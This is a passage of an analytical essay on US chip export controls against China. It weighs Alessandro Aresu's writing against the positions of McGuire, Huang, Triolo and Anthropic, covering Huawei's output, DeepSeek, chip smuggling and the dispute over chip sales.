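Reviews of Aresu's 2025 book suggest that it is mostly about something other than the controls' effect on Chinese chipmaking and AI, although its title says that China has won. Much of the book's commentary comes from Wang Huning, who wrote *America Against America* (1991) about his own journey in the United States, so its confident lines are not necessarily Aresu's forecasts. Neither Perulli nor Giuntini reports a prediction about when China will make its own advanced chips.

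Both reviewers describe an argument about people and production. Perulli says one chapter covers a "war for talent" and lists pages of names of Chinese students and scholars in American research. He summarises its message as a warning that America's days are numbered unless it keeps drawing on Chinese, or perhaps Indian, minds. The next chapter is about China's obsession with industrial production. Perulli mentions Xiaomi, which makes a car in 76 seconds and a smartphone in 60, and AI companies whose founders' education and careers are half Chinese and half American.

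Giuntini takes the title more literally. He writes that, for Aresu, China has already prevailed in technology and industry by holding the key points of the digital revolution and advanced manufacturing. This is easy to accept for batteries, electric cars and smartphones, but it does not fit AI chips, where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML hold the chokepoints Aresu describes elsewhere. Giuntini adds that the book acknowledges China's remaining technological dependence, as well as its debt, ageing population and social tensions.

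Judging by the reviews, Aresu does not resolve the tension between compute and scale, but he gives more weight to scale. He still counts dependence on foreign technology among China's remaining weaknesses. Giuntini reports that Aresu is most uncertain about where China's scientists will want to live and whether America's appeal will survive Trump's hostility to China. If that decides the contest, US visa policy could matter more than chip policy.

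### ASML's challengers, Chinese suppliers and Moonshot

*State and prospects of the challenge to Asml's monopoly* (2026) looks at several young companies that hope to break or weaken the Dutch company ASML's hold on lithography. Substrate, an American company, has money from the investor Peter Thiel and from the CIA's venture capital fund. xLight, also American, wants to improve the light source inside ASML's machines. Lace Lithography in Norway plans to draw patterns with beams of helium atoms instead of light. Aresu gives them little chance of competing with ASML, and recalls that Lyncean Technologies, an earlier Californian challenger, went bankrupt in 2022.

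His reason applies to China as well. ASML has spent decades combining optics, precision mechanics, chemistry, measurement and software, in close cooperation with its suppliers and customers. Printing a very fine pattern once in a laboratory is much easier than building a machine that does so all day in a factory. Aresu is sure that the Chinese projects will survive, because Beijing considers a less vulnerable chip supply chain existential, whereas the Western companies could lose their funding when political attention moves on. But he judges that the Chinese projects are also still far from real production capacity, including the one in Shenzhen that became known as a "Manhattan Project" through a Reuters investigation.

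This is the clearest statement in his recent writing that denying China technology still works at the hardest point in the supply chain. It also shows the limits of arguing from China's scale, because China can pay for the effort indefinitely, but money and determination alone do not supply the experience that ASML and its partners have accumulated.

Chinese manufacturing and semiconductors remain central to Apple and Nvidia, according to Start Magazine's summary of another of Aresu's 2026 pieces, with Lens Technology and Innoscience as examples. Innoscience makes gallium nitride power chips, which lower the high voltage entering a data centre to the level a processor can use. It was the only Chinese company on the supplier list that Nvidia published for its new 800-volt power system, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Picks Innoscience as Sole Chinese Supplier for 800 VDC Power* (2025). Lens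 Technology, an Apple supplier, has announced plans to buy a maker of server racks that Nvidia has certified, according to TrendForce's *China's Apple Supplier Lens Tech Pivots to AI*. Neither the power chips nor the server racks need an advanced node, so Chinese companies can earn money from the AI boom, and make themselves useful to Nvidia, in areas that the controls on advanced chips do not cover.

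In *Aresu*, a review of the book on AI, Perulli (2024) mentions similar ties in the car industry, where Nvidia works with the Chinese companies Xpeng and BYD. He describes companies that want to sell everywhere but repeatedly face governments that cannot allow it.

Aresu's Start Magazine article on Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is about talent. It traces the career of the founder, Zhilin Yang, who studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and worked at Meta AI and Google Brain before starting the company in 2023. Yang gave a keynote at Nvidia's main conference in March 2026. Aresu suggests that readers look up a Carnegie Mellon research group and count the members born in China. He expects this pool of researchers to keep producing "surprises" with political consequences.

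*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Chip controls do little to stop an engineer like Yang from learning in Pittsburgh and California and taking home knowledge that helps build such models. But Yang still needed chips to train them. Aresu does not discuss which chips Moonshot used or whether the controls held it back, so his article cannot show that talent makes up for a shortage of compute.

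In the 2023 paper, the 2024 and 2025 interviews, and the articles on ASML and Moonshot, Aresu also does not assess how good Huawei's Ascend AI chips are, how many advanced chips SMIC can make, or what the Chinese AI company DeepSeek achieved under the controls. Evidence on these companies would show most about how long the delay is. Perulli and Giuntini report no judgment on these points from his books either.

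## Where defenders and critics of the controls part from Aresu

Aresu never estimates how long the controls delay China. Anyone who wants to change American policy needs at least a rough estimate, because whether Washington gains more by withholding chips or by selling them depends on the length of the delay. Three positions dominate this debate, and Aresu partly agrees with each.

### Three positions

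Supporters of strict controls believe that China's main shortage is compute. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when it wrote the October 2022 rules, said they were needed to keep technology with military uses away from China's armed forces and intelligence services. Chris McGuire, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, made a fuller case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025. He compares the two countries by total computing power, meaning the number of AI chips each can make multiplied by the performance of each chip. China can wire many weak chips together, so quantity can make up for quality, but McGuire thinks China is short of both. He grants that China has replaced foreign suppliers in one industry after another, but considers chips "the single hardest thing on earth for them to indigenize", because Chinese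 factories lack the chipmaking machines and would have to copy those first.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He also said that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). If so, each sale gives China chips it could not soon make itself.

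Jensen Huang draws the opposite conclusion. According to *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that it is better to keep well-paid jobs in the United States and Chinese customers tied to American technology than to leave the market to Huawei. The tie is largely software, because engineers who have built programs on Nvidia's tools must rewrite and retest them before they can move to Huawei's chips. Every processor Nvidia sells also takes revenue from Huawei that would help pay for its next chip. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the H20 licences on similar grounds in July 2025, saying that a weaker American chip could deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it would otherwise use to grow and compete abroad.

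Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, has long argued that broad controls strengthen China's drive to replace foreign suppliers. Before the controls, a Chinese chipmaker had little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine when it could buy a better American or Japanese one, whatever the Communist Party planned. The controls removed that choice and gave companies a commercial reason to do what Beijing had been urging. Triolo could be right even if Huang is wrong about sales, because the controls may have pushed China towards self-sufficiency and lifting them now may not undo that.

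### Anthropic against Nvidia

The loudest quarrel over the controls is between two American companies, Anthropic and Nvidia, one of its major investors. In spring 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Fortune reported that Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". In May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published a paper calling for an end to chip smuggling and to distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. In *AI according to Anthropic*, Saporiti describes how the paper recast commercial competition in AI as a struggle between democracy and authoritarian rule.

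Aresu wrote about the dispute in his newsletter in 2026. According to Start Magazine's one-sentence summary of the piece, a "political factor" still shapes the positions both companies' leaders take on trade controls towards China. This is consistent with his older view that technology companies bargain with the state over what security requires. It also treats the two companies alike, although each likes to present itself as the one defending the national interest.

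A hostile Chinese account gives one version of what such a political factor might be. Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (roughly, "Behind the Nvidia Hearing, the Anthropic Faction's Five-Year Hunt"), begins with Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported that Nvidia's board had reinstated him ten days earlier, after input from the US government left the board confident that he posed no security risk. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, told Huang that he did not believe a word he said.

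Sleepy identifies Anthropic as the source of the hostility. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who runs the company's national security policy, urged a subcommittee chaired by Ricketts to keep H200-class chips out of China. Two days later Ricketts and a Democratic colleague introduced a bill to freeze the existing limits for 30 months. In 2026 a political fund spent more than $260,000 on Ricketts's re-election. The fund belongs to Public First, a network that received $40 million from Anthropic.

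These dates show an alliance, but they are poor evidence that Anthropic created the policy. The money for Ricketts came after his bill, and Sleepy recounts that in March 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended keeping China two generations behind. Anthropic announced its first large funding round that May. The company hired people who already believed in the controls and then paid to support politicians who agreed.

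Nvidia has an equally clear interest. Responding to Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind", McGuire points out that exporters gained a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were once Washington began to allow exports of chips slightly better than China's best. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies that the controls deprive of chips. Production figures, shipments and the models themselves are better evidence about Chinese AI than either company's claims.

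### Does scarce compute hold back Chinese AI?

McGuire's figures from autumn 2025 show the size of the gap he has in mind.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | about 5 million |
| Best chip in 2025 | Ascend 910C, slightly below an H100 on paper | about four times an H100 |
| Best chip planned for 2027 | roughly an H100 | about 26 times Huawei's |

The lower figure for Huawei comes from the US Commerce Department. McGuire inferred the higher one from a Bloomberg report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026. The performance figures come from the companies' own announcements. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027 and that both companies would make only their best model, which he admits is unrealistic. On those assumptions, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia. Even if 30% of the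 chips it made worked and three quarters of those survived packaging, he reckons this would take 11 million wafers. TSMC processes about 17 million a year for all its customers.

The calculation is more convincing about the order of magnitude than about any single number. McGuire himself puts the current gap at between tenfold and a hundredfold. He counts theoretical operations per second, but he says Nvidia's advantage in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, is smaller, at four to eight times. He also compares Nvidia's production for the whole world with Huawei's production for China. Anthropic's May paper cited Council on Foreign Relations figures that put Huawei's total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire produced those figures too, after he joined the Council, so they do not independently confirm his estimate.

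People who doubt that compute matters so much usually cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and put the cost of the final run at less than $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The H800 was the export version that BIS had allowed until October 2023, so R1 is evidence of what good engineers could do with somewhat limited American chips, but little evidence of what they could do without any. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

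The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend processors and had gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend to run the model. In 2026 DeepSeek released a model optimised for Huawei's chips. A *New York Times* article republished by Start Magazine treats the release as a step towards Chinese self-sufficiency in AI. But a model can run well on Huawei's chips without having been trained on them. Training requires thousands of processors to work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt the whole run, while a small group of chips can answer a user's question. The release is good evidence that Chinese companies can serve customers without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that they can build a leading model without it.

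Smuggling complicates every comparison. Emont and colleagues examined documents from Megaspeed, the Asian company that had employed the business associate involved in Huang's resignation. The documents list almost $12 billion in shipments of high-end Nvidia processors to Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. They record orders for hundreds of thousands of chips but don't show how many arrived or where they came from, and Megaspeed says its business is legal. On 4 December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, based on data their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had collected. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, several times what Huawei made in 2025.

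Estimates this large weaken Nvidia's earlier claim that reports of chip smuggling were tall tales. They also support McGuire's view that Chinese companies are short of chips, since companies with plenty would not pay smugglers for more. Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad, but engineers told Emont and colleagues that having the processors close by makes it easier to test, train and refine the most powerful models.

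Chinese and American models are much closer in ability than the chip figures would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. American companies have since released stronger ones, and in December 2026 the gap is still months. These comparisons cover only public models, so they miss any that companies keep for their own use.

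Smuggled and rented chips partly explain how China can be only months behind the United States with a small fraction of the computing power. Distillation does too, if Anthropic is right about how common it is. American compute is also spread over several rival companies and a billion users, while a single training run needs only some of it. McGuire concedes that China could perhaps gather enough chips to support one real competitor. The shortage would then affect the quality of China's best model less than how many such models it can develop and how many people can use them.

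None of this shows how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, or they might have wasted compute that they learned to save when chips were scarce. Aresu gives weight to both compute and talent, which fits the evidence reasonably well, but he doesn't quantify how much each matters.

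### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro became the best-known evidence for Triolo's side. Huawei released the phone at the end of August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, without extreme ultraviolet machines. Many people in Washington had assumed the controls would prevent this. Raimondo responded that there was no evidence SMIC could do it at scale.

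She was wrong about scale, at least in phones, since McGuire says Huawei now makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. But the Mate 60 Pro is weak evidence that the October 2022 rules caused the advance, because TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin mining machine in July 2022. The earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC, together with Beijing's own plans, are a more likely cause. Two years after the phone appeared, McGuire thought Chinese production was probably still stuck at 7 nanometres.

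He also makes a longer comparison that points the other way. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. Then Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the new ones were substantially worse. He says TSMC made many of those too, for buyers who then smuggled them to Huawei. According to the published plans, Huawei will match Nvidia's 2022 chip at the end of 2027.

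Triolo could reply that the 2019 chip was Chinese only in its design, and that China's ability to manufacture such chips at home has clearly grown. Both men can cite the same history because they measure substitution differently. If it means the Chinese share of what Chinese companies buy, the controls speed it up almost by definition, since those companies can no longer buy the foreign product. If it means the ability to make a chip as good as the foreign one, the controls lead China to try harder but deny it the tools, and Huawei's record suggests that the loss of tools has mattered more so far.

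Aresu's texts support both halves of that answer. Yangtze Memory's audit of its suppliers fits Triolo's argument, and Aresu's verdict on China's lithography projects is close to McGuire's. The car industry, Aresu's favourite precedent, is harder to reconcile with McGuire's case, because BYD never had a rival that was improving as fast as Nvidia. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed McGuire for ChinaTalk, also objects that Western carmakers neglected electric cars, which left China an opening, whereas Huawei and SMIC have to catch up with companies that attract much of the world's capital.

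### Would sales slow it?

Washington has in effect been testing Huang's argument since the summer of 2025, and the main obstacle has been Beijing, which discouraged purchases of the H20 and then held back the H200. Chinese officials particularly discouraged companies close to the government, according to Fortune (2025), and announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with a 2020 acquisition. In January 2026 The Decoder wrote that Beijing might also require buyers of Nvidia's chips to buy domestic ones. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the American chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

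Chinese companies have been keener than their government to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia earned $12.4 billion of revenue in China between January and July 2026, 7% of its worldwide total, according to Emont and colleagues. They also cite Culper Research, which attributes more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales in its last financial year to Chinese demand, including demand met through other countries. Culper is a short-seller that profits from bad news about Nvidia, but it is plausible that the true share is higher than 7%, since a researcher in Singapore told the reporters that Chinese demand explains the enormous size of South-East Asia's data centres.

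Huang is right that many Chinese engineers would stay with Nvidia if they could. But their preference would not necessarily deprive Huawei of customers, because Beijing can reserve part of the market for Chinese chips. Renting computing power abroad suited Beijing well, because developers could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia while Huawei kept its protected customers at home. Huawei planned to double its output during the same period.

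The trial is limited evidence. It lasted little more than a year, and the chips on offer were never Nvidia's best. Washington had also just stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again, which gave Chinese customers a reason to look for another supplier. Steady sales from 2022 onwards might have kept Chinese companies more dependent on US chips, and no figure from 2025 or 2026 can rule that out.

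Washington is now moving away from Huang's approach. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on rented compute, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Lutnick, whose department issued the rule, favours a softer line on chip exports, now a minority position in the administration. Start Magazine reports that Nvidia has also cut more than half of its authorised customers in Asia. If the rule works, Chinese developers who lose their rented chips will have to turn to Huawei or to smugglers, and their choice will show how far Huawei can already replace Nvidia.

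Aresu has not said in his interviews or the working paper whether sales would slow substitution. But his account of Made in China 2025, in which Chinese competitors gradually displaced their foreign partners, offers little support for Huang's position. Although the precedent applies only partly to Nvidia, because selling finished chips transfers less know-how than a joint venture does, it suggests that Aresu would expect sales to delay substitution at most.
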